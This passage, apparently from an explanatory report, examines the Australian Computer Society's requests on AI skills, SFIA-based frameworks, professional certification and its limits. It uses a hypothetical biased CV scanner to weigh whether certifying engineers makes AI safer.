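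## What did the society want on professional standards, certification and skills?

The 2024 guardrails would have placed duties on organisations. ACS also asked for measures aimed at their employees: training in 2023, a national framework for technology skills in 2025, and professional recognition in AI in 2026. It made all these requests after its submission to the 2023 consultation, so they do not show what the submission contained.

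### The 75 per cent forecast

In January 2024, Griggs claimed that AI would change 75 per cent of workers' roles. This did not match the forecast in ACS's *Australia's Digital Pulse* (2023), which was that eight technologies, including cloud computing, robotics and virtual worlds, would together affect about three-quarters of working hours by 2030. It forecast that AI alone would affect 25 per cent of working time and significantly affect almost 6 million people, or about half the workforce. ACS's *Digital Pulse 2023* (2023), which launched the report, had correctly described the 75 per cent as a share of hours.

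The analysts divided 229 occupations into 2,136 tasks and used academic research to estimate which tasks each technology could change. They counted an hour of work as affected whether the technology would replace the worker or only make the task easier, so even the lower figures need careful interpretation. Psychiatrists were among the most exposed occupations, with 100 per cent of their working time affected by the eight technologies, but this does not mean they will lose their jobs.

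The forecast supports broad training better than it supports professional standards for AI developers. Librarians and insurance agents were among the workers most exposed to AI, and they need to know how to use it rather than build it.

Most of the report's seven recommendations were about training and recruitment. ACS wanted a national digital skills strategy, courses designed around skills instead of occupations, career mentoring in schools, and a national platform to match people with technology jobs. It also wanted 500,000 women in technology roles by 2030 and more help for skilled migrants. The most detailed proposal was a Career Transition Scheme, which would pay people over 30 about $23,000 to spend six months retraining in technology. After a trial with 1,000 people, the scheme could take 5,000 a year, at a cost of roughly $700 million over a decade.

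ACS wrote that solutions to the skills problem "will not come from mandates" and preferred a training market that could adapt quickly. However, it proposed that ACS and other bodies assess whether technology courses were up to date.

### A national framework and SFIA

On 8 August 2025, ACS asked the government to fast-track a national framework for technology skills, in the same release that opposed a pause on the guardrails. The framework would build on the classification used by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, and align with international standards such as the Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA). ACS wanted the framework to reveal shortages of AI and other digital skills. Job titles are a poor guide to these shortages, since one company's "AI engineer" may train models while another's connects a ready-made chatbot to a website.

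SFIA consists of a list of skills and a scale of seven levels of responsibility. SFIA defines the levels partly by how independently people work, how much influence they have and how complex their work is. Each skill then has its own description at the levels where it applies. SFIA's *Machine learning* covers levels 2 to 6, including:

- **Level 2:** helps to prepare data and train models under routine supervision.
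- **Level 3:** trains and tests models with standard tools, puts them into use, monitors them, and explains their limits.
- **Level 5:** leads work on complex problems and sets the organisation's standards for machine learning.

SFIA's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and data ethics* describes a separate skill that covers assessing a system's effects on people. At level 3, a person does basic impact assessments under direction. At level 4, they do detailed ones and recommend changes, and at level 5, they review and approve other people's assessments.

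NIST, the US standards agency, says its cyber security workforce programme found SFIA's levels "particularly promising" when it compared existing models in 2022. That is a good reason to use SFIA as a common language, but the framework only describes work, so an employer or a body such as ACS still has to judge whether a particular person can do it.

In the August release, ACS also wanted employers to drop unnecessary degree requirements from job advertisements. The request is notable because ACS accredits degrees, and it suggests that the society was not simply trying to make technology jobs harder to enter. However, ACS sells another way to judge applicants, which employers would need if they relied less on degrees.

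### Professional recognition and the Office of AI

In July 2026 the government announced plans for an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to bring together the economic, social, environmental and national security sides of AI policy. ACS (2026) welcomed the plan on 15 July. Prins Ralston, who had succeeded Griggs as chief executive, said that "nationally consistent professional recognition" would help in AI, as in cyber security. ACS was already leading a consortium, CyberPath, that was developing a national framework for cyber security roles.

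Beau Tydd, the society's president, wanted funding for skills and professional development as well as regulation. Tydd warned that without people able to apply the rules, Australia could end up with "sophisticated governance architecture" but few of its benefits. The concern is reasonable, and the department had raised a similar one about assessors in 2024.

ACS made a more specific request eight days later in *Shaping AI = Skilling Our People* (2026). Ralston wanted the government to identify skills gaps and fund accredited micro-credentials (short qualifications in a narrow subject) "at scale". Tydd said workers and employers could not manage the change alone, and welcomed a Fair AI Taskforce intended to give workers more say in how AI affects them.

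The society did not explain what "professional recognition" would involve. In the trade press report *Australian Computer Society backs Office of AI plan*, Mitchell (2026) suggested that industry groups wanted the new office to influence skills, accreditation and workforce standards as well as regulation.

### How ACS certification works

The society may have had in mind something like its existing certification. It offers two main grades, Certified Technologist and Certified Professional. Applicants must join the society and provide a CV, their qualifications, evidence of their work and two referees. An assessor may interview them, but there is no exam. In June 2023 a new member living in Australia paid $374 for membership and $346.50 for the application.

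The society's certification guidelines, ACS (2024), set these requirements:

| Requirement | Certified Technologist | Certified Professional |
|---|---|---|
| General SFIA level | 3 | 5 |
| In-depth competence | At least one specialism at level 3 | At least one specialism at level 5 |
| Experience with an accredited technology degree | 1 year | 3 years |
| Experience with a degree in another field | 4 years | 6 years |
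| Experience with no qualification | 7 years | 10 years |
| Continuing education each year | 20 hours | 30 hours |

Members can count courses, conferences, reading, videos and podcasts towards their hours. Their certification lapses if they don't complete enough hours. ACS can audit members' records. According to ACS's *Maintain your hallmark of trust*, a member who fails an audit first discusses a plan to recertify, and ACS may revoke the certification if the member still does not comply.

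Certified members must also follow the code of ethics, in which ACS (2023) tells them not to take on work for which they lack the skills, not to discriminate unfairly when designing systems, and to reduce the risks their work creates for others. A disciplinary panel hears complaints under ACS's *National Regulations* (2023). The complainant presents the evidence, and the accused member can cross-examine them. If the evidence is sufficient, the member presents a defence and the panel decides whether to impose a penalty. The society can revoke certification after this process.

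Certified Professionals also join a Professional Standards Scheme, which limits the damages they may have to pay if a client sues them successfully. In return, they must meet the society's standards and, if they sell services to clients, hold insurance. ACS's *Continuing Professional Development* gives a cap of $2 million for the scheme that began in 2019. A newer scheme, set out in the ACT Government's *The Australian Computer Society Incorporated Professional Standards Scheme* (2024), runs until the end of 2029. Insurance makes a client more likely to collect compensation, but a client whose losses exceed the cap could still be left out of pocket.

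### Certification or a licence?

Certification shows employers and clients that a professional body has checked someone's skills, but people without it can still do the same work. Where a licence is required, as it is for doctors, the law forbids people to do the work without one. A licensing authority can therefore bar someone from the profession, while ACS can only take away its own certification and membership.

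The society's statements support certification, but in its releases of August 2025 and July 2026 it did not ask Parliament to stop unlicensed people from building AI. "Nationally consistent" recognition could mean that every state and employer accepts the same credential, which does not require a licence.

Voluntary certification can become much like a compulsory requirement in practice. The guardrails would have required the people overseeing high-risk AI to be "sufficiently qualified". If a regulator had accepted ACS certification as proof of this, many employers would probably have asked for it as a precaution, even without a law requiring it. Government departments could have a similar effect by preferring suppliers with certified staff. ACS did not ask for either measure in those releases, but both would be natural ways to give professional recognition more weight.

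A licence for AI work would also be difficult to design. ACS predicted in 2023 that "every worker will be a tech worker in some way". Parliament would have to decide whether to license only the engineer who trained a CV scanner's model, or also the recruiter who adjusts the scanner's settings.

### What certified engineers could do about a biased CV scanner

Suppose that the software company in the earlier example employs Certified Professionals to build its CV scanner.

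Certification could help in two ways. An engineer with level 5 skills in machine learning should know how to check whether the model rejects women more often than equally qualified men, and could make it a standard step before each release. The engineer also has a personal duty not to design a system that discriminates unfairly. If a manager wants to skip the test to meet a deadline, the engineer can cite the professional code as a reason to refuse. This duty would exist even if the government did not specifically require the company to test its AI.

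But the certificate does not guarantee that the engineer has these skills. A Certified Professional needs in-depth competence in only one specialism, which might be network security. SFIA lists checks for fairness and bias as something machine learning work *may* involve, so even a machine learning specialist may have little experience of them. The 2024 guidelines also used the eighth version of SFIA, which did not yet have the separate skill in AI and data ethics added in the ninth. ACS lists a certification specialism in cyber security, which requires four relevant skills, but it lists no specialism in AI. Adding a similar one for AI would make the credential much more informative.

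A more serious limit is that engineers do not control the company. Managers can overrule the engineer, give the work to someone without certification, or sell the tool despite a poor test result. An employer that buys the tool can ignore its instructions. Certification also gives rejected applicants no right to learn that AI assessed them or to challenge the decision, rights that two of the guardrails would have provided. An applicant could complain to ACS about the engineer, but would first have to find out who built the tool and gather evidence of misconduct. Even a successful complaint would not reopen the job application.

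SFIA's *A framework for AI skills* also places the responsibility on employers. It classes generative AI tools that screen candidates as high-risk and says employers must show they have controls on data quality, transparency and bias. Certified staff can help an employer meet these duties but are a poor substitute for them.

### Does certification make AI safer?

The best argument for certification is that the public cannot judge the people who build AI. A job applicant cannot inspect a CV scanner, and the employer that buys it may not know what to look for. ACS says in the preamble to its code that people may have little understanding of the systems they depend on, and that professionals therefore have a responsibility towards them. Assessment by experienced peers, a shared code and a complaints process could give the public some assurance.

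ACS also has a financial interest in the idea, since its 2019 presentation *Australian Computer Society CIGO Forum* lists certification among its products and services. Its July 2026 requests could increase demand for those services. In one of them, Ralston wanted the Office of AI to help base skills recognition on systems such as the Human Capability Record, a credentialing framework that ACS was already helping to develop. The society's expertise and its financial interest come from the same work, so both are relevant when assessing its requests.

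On its certification page, ACS also tells prospective members that professionalism may help the sector avoid "regulatory impositions" like those in banking, financial planning and construction. This reason for certification is in some tension with the society's support for mandatory rules. A government that wanted both certified professionals and legal duties on companies could reasonably ask whether ACS was offering certification to add to regulation or to avoid some of it.

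ACS calls certification "the best risk mitigation strategy for business", but its evidence is mostly about careers. It says Certified Professionals earn more than people who hold only qualifications from technology vendors. The pay gap is hard to interpret, because Certified Professionals generally need several years of experience and a senior level of responsibility, which both tend to raise pay anyway. In ACS's *Inside certification* (2026), Bessie Holland, the society's skills manager, cited better career prospects, international recognition and employers' trust, but no evidence that certified people build safer or fairer systems.

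Insurance claims could in principle provide such evidence, if certified people caused fewer costly mistakes. However, ACS says that claims against technology professionals are rare, and that there was too little data on them to help it set the liability cap for the 2019 scheme. A more direct test would be to compare AI systems built by certified and uncertified teams with similar experience, and count how often each team found bias before release.

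Few people hold the credential, which also limits what it can achieve. About 1,500 Certified Professionals entered the liability scheme when it began in 2019, and Australia had 928,000 technology workers in 2022. Even if their number had tripled by then, Certified Professionals would have made up less than half of 1 per cent of that workforce.
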